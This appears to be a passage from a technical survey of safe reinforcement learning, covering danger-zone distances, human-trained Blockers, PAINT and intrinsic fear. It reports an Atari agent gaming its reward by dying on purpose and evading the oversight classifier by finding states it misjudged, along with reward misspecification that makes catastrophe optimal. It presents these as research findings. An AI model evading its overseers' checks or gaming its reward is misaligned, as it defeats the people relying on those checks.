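d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car goes on accelerating at a for the whole response time and then brakes at b_min, which is weaker than b_max. At the distance d, the rear car just avoids a collision.

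*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses ρ = 0.6 s, a = 5 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the terms are

16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2 = 48.3 metres.

This is close to a German rule of thumb, which takes half the speed in km/h as the distance in metres. The distance depends heavily on b_max. To be ready for a front car that stops instantly, a driver would have to leave out the last term and keep a distance of 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this setting because traffic could not flow normally.

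A car closer than the RSS distance to the one in front can still avoid a crash. It crashes only if the front car brakes hard and the rear car responds no better than the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance never hits the one in front if, whenever the distance becomes too short, it brakes by at least b_min after its response time. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or drives backwards. The RSS distance thus defines a danger zone that a car can still leave without crashing, which is what the radius k should provide.

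A measure based only on current speeds would give a very different zone. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a car travelling at 36 km/h, 3 cm behind another car and 0.01 m/s faster. At that closing speed the cars would take three seconds to touch, and an automatic emergency braking system would classify the situation as safe. With the parameters above, the RSS formula requires a gap of almost 15 metres.

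Pedestrians are harder to model than cars because their routes are less predictable. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers every path a pedestrian might take on a residential street, but limits how sharply the pedestrian can change direction. That limit strongly affects how often a car enters the danger zone on such a street.

### How often drivers come too close

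Recordings of real traffic roughly indicate the visit rate. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) checked recordings of merging traffic against a safe distance derived from German traffic law, assuming a one-second reaction time. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Their formula is related but not identical to RSS's, and merging traffic is more crowded than most traffic.

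*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed over 14 million data points recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. More than half of the drivers always kept a safe distance, and most of the others fell short of it only slightly.

Real emergencies are much rarer. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, examined three hours of traffic on Los Angeles freeways and found that drivers braked at 4 m/s² or more in 0.15% of car-following cases. The roads and the units of counting differ from those of Esterle and colleagues, so we can't divide one figure by the other. But a driver can clearly be too close fairly often and still rarely have to brake hard.

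The result also depends on the response time. Elli's fit of the RSS formula to the freeway data has a response time of 1.92 seconds, while the assumed value for an automated car is 0.5 seconds. With the other parameters as above, the safe distance at 100 km/h is 131 metres for the slower response and 43 metres for the faster one. A gap of 60 metres is therefore inside the danger zone for the slower driver but outside it for the automated car.

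None of these figures is the visit rate of an optimal driver. Some people follow too closely because they are inattentive, and a better driver would do so less. Others do it to save time or to stop people from cutting in, and an optimal policy might do it for the same reasons. Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, derived a following distance from accident-free traffic on German highways and found it considerably shorter than the RSS distance. They conclude that RSS gives up traffic flow for safety. If they are right, an optimal policy will sometimes enter the danger zone because doing so increases its reward.

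### Optimal for which reward?

A policy is optimal only with respect to a particular reward. A designer who believes that an optimal driver would never hit a pedestrian is thinking of the reward she intends. The agent optimises the reward she wrote down, and if that reward contains a mistake, an optimal agent may seek out the catastrophe.

A small change to the cliff walk can make catastrophe optimal. Suppose a fall ends the episode instead of sending the agent back to the start, and gives a reward of −1 like any other move. The best policy is then to step off the cliff immediately, for a return of −1 instead of −13. This remains the best policy unless the reward for a fall is below −13. The designer may never have meant to reward falling, but a penalty on every step gives the agent an incentive to end the episode quickly.

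In Adventure Seeker a fall also ends the episode without a penalty, but every step on the hill earns a positive reward, so the best policy is to stay on it. If the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, higher positions would still be better than lower ones, but every step would earn a negative reward. The best policy would then be to head for an edge and fall off.

The labels and the reward can also conflict in less obvious ways. In the Atari game Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues used the score as the reward and counted a lost life as a catastrophe. Agents trained with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives early on, but later seemed to accept more losses in exchange for a higher score. If risking a life is a good way to score points, a policy that maximises the score will not avoid losing lives.

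The assumption that optimal behaviour stays away from catastrophe can be true for the intended reward but false for the written one. The written reward determines what the agent tries to do, and the designer adds the penalty to it, but whether a wide safety margin sacrifices anything of value depends on the intended reward. If the two rewards differ, a penalty on danger states may considerably lower the return under the written reward and still be an improvement under the intended one.

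### Estimating the visit rate

Before estimating ε, a designer has to specify the catastrophe states, the distance measure, the radius and the reward, because changing any of these can change the estimate. The designer can then estimate ε in three ways, each of which can expose errors in the others.

A designer with a simulator or a table of transitions can compute an optimal policy, run it, and measure the share of steps it spends in the danger zone. She should do this for several radii, because ε can rise sharply as the radius grows. In the cliff walk with a 1% chance of slipping, the higher path is optimal. Its visit rate is about 0.07 at a radius of 2, but about 0.87 at a radius of 3, because the zone then includes the row that the path runs along.

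The main weakness of this method is that the model may be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a simulator can predict the accident rate of one driving policy accurately and still be wrong about another, because the second policy may do things the simulator does not represent. An optimal policy is especially likely to expose such gaps. If the simulator underestimates noise near an edge, the computed policy will go closer to the edge than it should, and the estimate of ε will be too high.

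The designer can also use recordings of skilled operators to measure how much time they spend in the danger zone. This requires no model of the rewards, but she still needs a way to tell which recorded states are in the zone. Experts are also not optimal, so a cautious one visits the zone less often than an optimal policy would, and a careless one more often.

Finding no visits in the recordings is weak evidence unless there are many recordings. If an event has probability p, it will be absent from 1/p independent samples about 37% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 3/p samples, so ruling out a visit rate of 1% at that level requires around 300. Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so the number of separate drives is a better guide to the sample size than the number of time steps.

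The designer can add a penalty λ for entering danger states, find the best policy for each of several values of λ, and compare the policies by the original reward, without the penalty. This directly measures how much reward the agent gives up by staying away from those states.

In the cliff walk without slips, the return stays at −13 up to λ = 0.2, then drops to −15 and stays there however large the penalty becomes. The assumption is false, but avoiding the danger zone takes only two extra moves. By the same rough calculation as before, an Adventure Seeker player that hovers at 0.92 instead of 0.96 spends only about 1% of its time above 0.95 and gives up about 4% of its reward. This small loss may be why intrinsic fear works on the hill even though an optimal player would spend much of its time in the danger zone.

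The opposite result is also possible. In the earlier narrow bridge example, ε is tiny, but a large enough penalty keeps the agent from crossing, so it loses nearly all of its return. A small ε limits the lost return only if the penalty is also moderate, which is why the bound depends on both.

The comparison is easiest to interpret when the designer can solve for the best policy exactly. With trained agents, the differences also reflect how well training went. On Seaquest, agents with the penalty scored higher than those without it, so the agents without it were not optimal for the score. This shows that the penalty helped the agents learn, but not that an optimal policy stays out of the danger zone.

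If the return falls sharply as λ rises, the designer should look at what the unpenalised policy does inside the zone. If a robot barber is shaving closely there, it is earning reward as she intended, and she needs a smaller radius or a different method. If an agent is stepping off a cliff to end the episode, the reward is wrong, and she should correct it before estimating ε again.

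## Giving the agent the distance, by sensor or by human supervision

To estimate the visit rate, a designer needs a way to tell which states lie in the danger zone. An agent needs the same information to stay out of the zone while it learns. Some agents get it from a sensor that measures the distance directly, and others depend on a person to recognise danger.

### An island with a distance sensor

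*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems. In one, Island Navigation, the agent is a robot that moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Entering a water cell breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, which it has to keep above zero even while it is learning.

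One move changes the distance to water by at most 1, so an agent with a reading of 2 or more can try any action without getting wet. At a reading of 1, at least one of the four neighbouring cells is water, and the agent can't tell which from the reading alone. But it can safely undo its last move, because it has just come from dry land. An agent that starts at a reading of 2 or more, moves at random there and steps back whenever the reading falls to 1 will never touch the water. However, it can't cross a strip of land one or two cells wide, because every cell on the strip has a reading of 1. To cross one, it also has to learn what water looks like.

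This rule doesn't need the distance assumption, because the task only requires the robot to stay dry and allows it to walk along the shore. A designer who also believes that the best path rarely touches the shore can penalise every cell with a reading of 1 before training begins, which creates a danger zone of radius k = 2.

Leike and colleagues suggest several ways to use the distance signal. An algorithm could treat it as a constraint when improving the policy, or a separate fail-safe policy could take over just before a violation. The agent could also learn an extra reward that steers it away from bad states, as in the work they cite on intrinsic fear. They tested two standard algorithms that do none of this, A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Neither could handle a constraint, so the distance had no effect on them. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than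 100 times while learning.

### What the true distance changes

Mani and colleagues tested a simpler use of the signal by adding the distance to the agent's input without changing the algorithm. An agent can memorise a sequence of moves on a single fixed island, so they made four maps with different starts, goals and water, and picked one at random for each episode. One DQN received only an image of the grid, and another received the image and the true distance. The agents received a reward only at the goal and a penalty for entering the water.

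The DQN without the distance became too cautious. After its early penalties, it gave low Q-values to every state and did not distinguish cells beside the water from cells further inland. It couldn't stand still, so it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out at 100 steps. The DQN with the distance gave low values to cells with a reading of 1 and high values to cells with a reading of 3. It explored more of the island and converged to an optimal policy.

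This DQN wasn't told that a low distance reading was bad and had to fall in to learn it, so the experiment doesn't meet the standard of staying dry from the first step. The reading probably helped the network learn more from each fall. A reading of 1 means the same thing on all four maps, so the network could link the penalty to that number. With images alone, a network first has to learn what the dangerous cells have in common, and until it does, a penalty in one cell also lowers its estimates for others. Low estimates discourage the exploration needed to correct them.

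This overcaution is the reverse of the forgetting in Adventure Seeker, because here penalties from dangerous states spread to safe ones. Resetting an agent during training is one known remedy when it is stuck on its early experience. When Mani and colleagues tried this with a DQN, the agent failed significantly more often and performed little better.

The island experiment is good evidence that an exact distance helps a learner, but outside a grid, physical distance is often a poor guide to danger. The four test maps were all used in training, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would cope with a new island.

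The overcaution does occur in harder tasks. In one, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. When Mani and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of drops to 0.01, a standard constrained algorithm learned to keep the hand still. They had no exact distance to give the agent in this task, so they used an estimate learned from experience.

### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

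A person can often recognise danger that no sensor measures. In the method of Saunders and colleagues, a person checks each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The program stores each state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions. Once it performs well on examples it was not trained on, it replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

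The Blocker has to stay in place, because an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action.

The person in this method only has to judge whether the next action is catastrophic, not estimate a distance. This works for what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which a different action can still prevent at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter a forbidden area can move up instead. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In the earlier icy corridor example, a person who waited until the agent was one step from the catastrophe would be too late. They would have to block the step onto the ice,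 which requires knowing how the ice works.

When catastrophes are locally avoidable, blocking doesn't need the distance assumption. A robot barber could shave as closely as possible if someone reliably stopped it before it cut the skin. The environment must also be slow enough for a person to react, which rules out many physical tasks.

Two of the researchers oversaw the agent in three Atari games, which they slowed down to do so. The human phase lasted about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The table compares this agent with one that had no oversight and with the penalised but unblocked agent described earlier. The totals are order-of-magnitude estimates from the published graphs.

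| Game | Catastrophe | No oversight | Penalties only | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Hundreds of thousands | Tens | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Hundreds of thousands | Over 100,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on the first level | Tens of thousands | About 10,000 | One per 10,000 frames |

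Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and the blocked agents earned more reward than the penalised ones. The Pong Blocker also prevented every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with. One of those agents had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player. An agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The reward function therefore favoured the event that the researchers had labelled a catastrophe.

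An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger because this position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that explores at random and gains from dying is in effect searching for images that the Blocker gets wrong.

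They then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This is a large improvement for so little work, but the agent still dies about 100 times per million frames.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method on Island Navigation. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps, then a classifier took over. One agent learned by an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly from its results. Another first planned with a learned model of the island, which gave its classifier more varied examples.

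On held-out examples, the planning agent's classifier caught every unsafe move, but the agent still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without the classifier. The ordinary agent's classifier caught 96% of unsafe moves in the test, but only reduced the number of catastrophes from 188 to 157. The test probably didn't reveal these failures because its examples came from early in training, and the agent later reached states unlike them.

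A classifier can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking almost everything. After 750 steps of supervision, the ordinary agent's classifier caught all unsafe moves, but only 52% of the moves it flagged were unsafe and its overall accuracy was 55%. These figures imply that it flagged nearly nine in ten safe moves.

### The cost of a person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a Blocker as

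C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person takes per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The formula implies that training a Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of uninterrupted labelling, or almost a year at eight hours a day with no days off. Dangers that appear late in a game also increase the time needed. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent until it had found all the ledges in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year.

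One of their proposed remedies is for the person to watch only when the agent is near danger. Knowing the distance would help here, even if the agent never used it. If the agent spent 1% of its time in the danger zone, and every attempted catastrophe started from there, the 110 days would shrink to about 27 hours. But the signal that calls the person back must not miss a dangerous state, because nobody would be watching if it did.

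### An agent that asks for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) have the agent decide when it needs a person. Their method, PAINT, is for mistakes that a person can undo but the agent can't, such as a robot arm pushing an object off a table. They call a state *irreversible* if the agent can't get back from it to its starting conditions, a definition similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's way-back criterion.

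Xie and colleagues assume that an optimal policy visits only reversible states. If we treat irreversible states as catastrophes, this is the distance assumption with radius 1 and visit rate 0. For example, the optimal policy may work right at the edge of a table, as long as nothing falls off.

PAINT needs few labels because once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until a person resets the environment. Each run therefore has at most one point where it becomes irreversible, and the agent can find it by binary search. It asks the person whether the middle state is reversible, discards the half whose labels are now known, and repeats. This takes about 9 questions for a run of 500 steps and 17 for a run of 100,000. The person answers them on the same visit as the reset.

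The labels change the reward. Let R_min be the lowest reward in the task and m a small positive margin. If an action leads to state s′, the agent learns from the surrogate reward

r̃ = r if s′ is reversible, and R_min − m if s′ is irreversible.

An agent that gets stuck receives R_min − m at every step from then on, so the value of getting stuck is (R_min − m) / (1 − γ). In a deterministic environment, any action that leads to a reversible state has a value at least m higher, whatever policy the agent follows, because it earns at least R_min immediately and at least R_min − m at every later step. In a random environment, the margin m may have to be larger.

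A classifier trained on the labels estimates whether new states are reversible. When its estimate for the current state falls below 0.5, the agent calls for help. The agent may first take a few hundred random actions, which provide more examples of irreversible states if it really is stuck.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches, it used about 3,260 labels, while safe-learning methods that need a label at every step used 200,000. For a running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT used about 8,700 labels and those methods used 3 million. PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug on a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many on these kinds of manipulation tasks. The running robot needed around 750 resets with PAINT.

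These figures don't include all the help the agents received. All the agents except the running robot started with demonstrations of the task, and the one that moved the mug also had 1,000 examples of irreversible states. However, a variant that requested labels only for states where the classifier's prediction was uncertain solved the maze about equally well with fewer than 100 labels.

### Comparing the three sources

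PAINT and human blocking suit different kinds of harm. PAINT learns about irreversible states by entering them, which is acceptable if the result is a mug on the floor but not if it is an injured pedestrian. Blocking can prevent even the first catastrophe, but someone has to watch every step until the Blocker is ready.

| | Distance sensor | Human blocking | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Building a sensor for the hazard | Constant attention during early training | Occasional resets and questions |
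| Catastrophes during learning | None, if a safe rule for using the signal exists | None while a reliable person watches | Some, which a person must be able to undo |
| States the agent has never visited | Covered, if the sensor detects the hazard there | Covered while the person watches, later only if they resemble earlier examples | Covered only if they resemble earlier examples |

A sensor measures the distance in each state, so it doesn't have to generalise from examples. But it covers only the hazard it was built for, so a sensor for water won't detect a cliff. The two classifiers can learn about any hazard that a person recognises, but they need examples of it first.

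The effect of a wrong signal depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose the island sensor always reads one too high. An agent with a fixed rule that every move is safe at a reading of 2 will walk into the water. A DQN that learns what the readings mean from experience can learn that 2 is dangerous, but only after falling in a few times. Random errors are harder to learn to correct for, because the same reading then comes from both safe and dangerous cells.

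A miss by the Blocker may cause a catastrophe, and a false alarm prevents a harmless action. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low blocking threshold, then raising it until the agent can learn the task. They also suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

In PAINT, a single wrong answer can mislabel a long stretch of a run. Suppose a 500-step run becomes irreversible after step 100, but the person mistakenly calls step 250 reversible. The search then looks only at later steps, so states 101 to 250 all get the wrong label. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues tried asking about ten neighbouring states and taking the majority answer. In the maze, they mislabelled trench states 20% of the time, and the agent succeeded in about 60% of attempts. When the errors affected safe states beside the trenches instead, it succeeded in about 80%.

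If the classifier mistakes an irreversible state for a reversible one, the agent doesn't call for help and may stay stuck for a long time. Xie and colleagues warn that this can happen when a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training.

They also prove that if the classifier's estimate is wrong by at most δ in every state, such errors reduce the return by at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + m) / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the highest reward. This limit gives little reassurance in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, m = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is 220, but no policy can earn a return above 100.

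Some errors do not harm the current task. In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everything else as irreversible, including open floor from which the agent could easily have returned. The error even helped by leaving the agent less to explore. But if the designer moved the goal to another part of the maze, the same classifier would steer the agent away from it.

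## Learning which states are dangerous from past catastrophes

The intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues works without a distance sensor or a person watching the agent. It needs only a catastrophe detector and a radius, which is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. After each catastrophe, the method trains a second neural network, the fear model, to recognise the states within that radius. The agent then loses reward for entering any state the fear model marks as dangerous.

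### The intrinsic fear algorithm

The method adds a fear model F and two stores of past states, a *danger buffer* and a *safe buffer*, to an ordinary DQN. The fear model takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the greedy action, or occasionally a random one, and the program stores the step in the replay buffer.
2. If the step ended in a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states into the danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into the safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all of its states go into the danger buffer.
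3. The program updates the DQN on a random sample of stored steps, using the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). If the step ended the episode, the target is r − λ.
4. The program updates the fear model on a sample drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

For example, suppose a step in Adventure Seeker earns a reward of 0.97, the best next action has an estimated value of 90, and γ is 0.99. The ordinary target is 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 ≈ 90.1. With a fear factor of 40 and a fear model output of 0.9, the penalty is 40 × 0.9 = 36 and the target drops to 54.1.

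Early in training, the fear model has few examples, so its outputs are close to arbitrary. The program therefore raises the fear factor gradually, using λ · t/n at step t until it reaches the full λ at step n. In Adventure Seeker, λ is 40 and n is 1,000, so the factor is 10 at step 250 and 40 from step 1,000 onwards. Lipton and colleagues phased in the fear factor for every task because this made training more stable.

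Anyone who implements the method has to decide when to add states to the safe buffer and when to subtract λ. According to the paper's prose, states enter the safe buffer only after a catastrophe, so an agent that has stopped failing adds none, but the pseudocode adds them on every uneventful step. The pseudocode also subtracts λ at the end of every episode. This is right in Adventure Seeker, where every episode ends in a fall, but it would penalise success in a task where reaching the goal ends the episode.

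### What balanced sampling does

A DQN forgets catastrophes because they make up a shrinking share of its training data once it avoids them. Suppose an agent has had 100 catastrophes with a radius of 5, which gives 500 danger states, and has since passed through a million safe states. If the program drew 32 states at random from all of these, about one sample in 60 would contain a danger state. Balanced sampling puts 16 danger states in every sample, however long ago the last catastrophe was. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer stays small and can keep all its entries.

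The DQN itself can still forget. But when drift in its estimates leads the agent back towards the edge, the agent enters the danger zone several steps before the catastrophe and starts to receive penalties. These correct the estimates while the agent can still turn round.

Balanced sampling also changes the meaning of the fear model's output. Lipton and colleagues describe it as the probability of a catastrophe within k steps. But suppose the danger buffer has 1,000 entries, the safe buffer has 99,000, and some state appears 10 times in the first and 990 times in the second. A catastrophe followed 1% of visits to this state. Yet the state makes up 1% of each buffer, so the fear model sees it equally often with either label and learns to output 0.5. In general, a fear model that fits its data perfectly outputs

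F(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + n(s)),

where d(s) is the state's share of the danger buffer and n(s) its share of the safe buffer. With a fear factor of 40, the penalty in this example is 20. If the output were the true probability, it would be 0.4. A designer who sets λ as though F were a probability can therefore end up with a penalty many times larger than she intended.

### How the learned danger zone differs from the defined one

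Under Definition 2.1, a danger state is one from which the agent could reach a catastrophe in fewer than k transitions. The danger buffer contains only states from which the agent actually reached one, within about k steps, so the learned danger zone can omit states that meet the definition. If an agent in Adventure Seeker has only ever fallen off the upper edge, its danger buffer contains no states near the lower edge, although a fall there is just as fatal. Cart-Pole has four kinds of catastrophe, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the screen, and the fear model may need examples of each.

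The radius can also include harmless states. If a car waits at a junction for 15 steps and then pulls out into a lorry, a radius of 20 steps labels the whole wait as dangerous. When later waits end safely, the same states also enter the safe buffer, and their predicted danger falls.

This correction depends on where the agent goes. By the formula above, F falls towards zero in a region where the agent spends most of its time safely, and rises towards 1 in a region it has stopped visiting after a few catastrophes. This could help explain why intrinsic fear works in Adventure Seeker, where an optimal player spends much of its time in the defined zone. If the player hovers safely at some height for long enough, the penalty there mostly disappears. The same effect makes an early mistake hard to correct, since an agent that avoids a harmless region collects no evidence that the region is harmless.

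*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) proves a related result about programs that infer what is forbidden by observing experts who never fail. These experts avoid both the failure states and every state from which failure is inevitable, so a program can't tell the two apart from their behaviour. The set of states it infers to be forbidden therefore depends on the dynamics of the system. For example, a set inferred from lorry drivers would include states from which a car with better brakes could still stop. The same caution applies to a fear model, since the states that lead to a crash also depend on the vehicle.

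### The experiments and the choice of radius

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear on their two toy problems and on three Atari games. On the toy problems, both kinds of agent used networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

| Task | Radius k | Fear factor λ | Result with intrinsic fear, compared with a plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | All agents stop falling within 14 runs |
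| Cart-Pole | 20 | Not reported | Far better performance |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Higher score, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Higher score, fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Learns to score, while the DQN never does |

Adventure Seeker is the clearest success, because the plain DQN keeps falling for as long as it trains. In Freeway, intrinsic fear helped the agent learn faster rather than remember a catastrophe that the DQN had forgotten. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Over a few thousand episodes, a DQN that explored at random never scored, so it had no rewards to learn from. Intrinsic fear penalised states that led to being hit by a car, which gave the agent a signal long before its first point.

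The small fear factor in Seaquest would make it easier for agents to trade lives for points, as they seemed to do there. If the program clips rewards to 1, as DQN implementations often do, the reward for shooting one fish exceeds the penalty for entering a state that the fear model marks as dangerous with full certainty. Because intrinsic fear is only a penalty, an agent will still enter dangerous states when the reward is high enough.

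The radius mattered most in Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero output for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe. Each step here lasts 0.02 seconds, so the warning came 0.1 seconds ahead, too late for the agent to save the pole. On the better runs, the fear model often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate values help the DQN distinguish slightly dangerous states from hopeless ones. A radius of 20 extends the warning to 0.4 seconds.

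In Adventure Seeker, a radius of five steps is enough because a player can turn round at once. In Pong, by contrast, Saunders and colleagues place the decisive error hundreds of frames before the lost point. A radius long enough to include that error would also label most of the ordinary play before the lost point as dangerous.

The danger zone may be why intrinsic fear worked when replaying stored catastrophes more often did not. Lipton and colleagues conclude from that failed baseline that a danger zone seems necessary. However, intrinsic fear also used a different penalty, and they report no test that combined the extra replay with a penalty of 40 on the fall alone. The short-radius runs in Cart-Pole are better evidence that the zone matters, because they kept the method the same and the agent failed when its warnings came too late.

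### Predicting the number of steps to failure

The fear model reduces danger to a single number, so a state that always leads to a catastrophe in 15 steps can look the same as one that always does so in two. The *steps-to-cost* model of Mani and colleagues instead predicts how many steps remain before a catastrophe. It groups the steps up to a horizon of 40 or 80 into bins of four and outputs a probability for each bin. The last value it outputs is the probability of staying safe throughout the horizon.

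At the end of each episode, the program labels every state with δ, the number of steps that passed before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the agent reached none, δ is the full horizon. The loss for a state is −log p(δ), where p(δ) is the probability the model assigned to that label. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05.

This loss is lowest when the predictions match the observed frequencies. At the edge of the ice in the earlier corridor example, the frequencies were 0.5 for three steps, 0.125 for five and 0.375 for staying safe. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies has an average loss of 0.97, compared with 1.10 for a model that gives each outcome a probability of one third.

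The program appends the predicted distribution to the agent's input instead of subtracting anything from the reward, and the agent learns for itself how to respond. Mani and colleagues added the prediction to four algorithms that try to keep the expected cost per episode below a limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the policy change that most improves the return within the limit. TRPO-PID continually adjusts the weight on cost, SauteRL includes the remaining cost budget in the agent's input, and CRPO alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost.

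The table gives the averages over five random seeds for the pen task, where each drop counts as a failure.

| Algorithm | Return, without prediction | Return, with prediction | Drops in training, without | Drops in training, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 | 5,963 | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 | 4,094 | 9,100 | 6,316 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 8,800 | 5,752 | 4,626 |

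For CPO, the prediction cut the number of drops by 28% and raised the return by 73%. In a simulated driving task, it increased CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total cost of collisions by about a quarter. It improved both performance and safety in all 16 combinations of four algorithms and four tasks. Many of the improvements, such as SauteRL's gain in return on the pen task, are small relative to the variation between seeds, but their consistency is hard to attribute to chance.

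An extra input also has to come early enough to be useful. Mani and colleagues suggest that SauteRL does badly on the pen and driving tasks because its extra input, the remaining budget, doesn't change until the first failure.

In ablations, an agent using CPO and given a single number for the likelihood of failure under its current policy did no better than plain CPO, which already estimates its future cost internally. A full distribution learned only from the current policy helped, but less than one learned from recent past policies. In the driving task, finer bins worked better, and lengthening the horizon beyond about 50 steps brought no further benefit.

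The prediction was especially helpful when the agent's observations were complicated. In PointGoal, a navigation task with hazard zones, it raised CPO's return from 6.45 to 11.63 when the agent used laser distance readings. When the agent saw only camera images, the return rose from 2.54 to 8.13, and the cost fell from 2.0 to 1.7 per hundred steps.

Mani and colleagues also tested whether the model transfers between tasks. They trained it on PointButton, where an agent has to press buttons in the right order, then used it in PointGoal without further training. The agent learned faster than with plain CPO, but its final return was lower than that of an agent whose model was trained in PointGoal from the start, because the two tasks have different hazards. Training the transferred model further in PointGoal removed this disadvantage, and the agent met its cost limit sooner.

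Like the fear model, this model can't detect danger beyond its horizon, such as a long one-way track to a cliff, and it doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones. Unlike intrinsic fear, it could also forget past failures, because the program discards its oldest data. If an agent stopped failing for long enough, the buffer would contain no failures. The experiments hardly test this, because every task allowed some cost in each episode.

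### Penalising closeness or reporting it

A penalty changes the agent's objective, so if the distance assumption is false, the agent may give up reward to stay out of the danger zone. Adding a prediction to the input avoids this drawback because the agent can ignore it. The best policy available is at least as good as before, even if it enters the danger zone. For example, a robot barber could learn that its blade is one step from the skin and still shave closely.

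The steps-to-cost model calculates its prediction from the state the agent already observes, so it adds no new information within a single task. It helps because the policy network doesn't have to work out which states are dangerous from rewards alone. But the prediction doesn't protect the agent by itself, because the agent still needs a penalty or a cost limit to make failure worth avoiding and has to learn what the prediction means. Intrinsic fear, by contrast, discourages the agent from entering a danger state as soon as the fear model recognises it.

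Penalties are also hard to set. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot moves recklessly if the penalty for a collision is low and hardly explores if it is high. Mani and colleagues' DQN was also timid on the island, and they attribute such timidity to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on a network.

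A fear penalty could make the problem worse because it applies to every state the fear model marks as dangerous, not only to the catastrophe. Phasing in the penalty's weight, λ, gives the agent time to explore first. But the penalty sped up learning in Freeway, where the agent had no reward to lose by being careful and avoiding cars is part of crossing the road. The risk of timidity is greatest when the agent must reach the reward by passing through states similar to those that preceded earlier failures.

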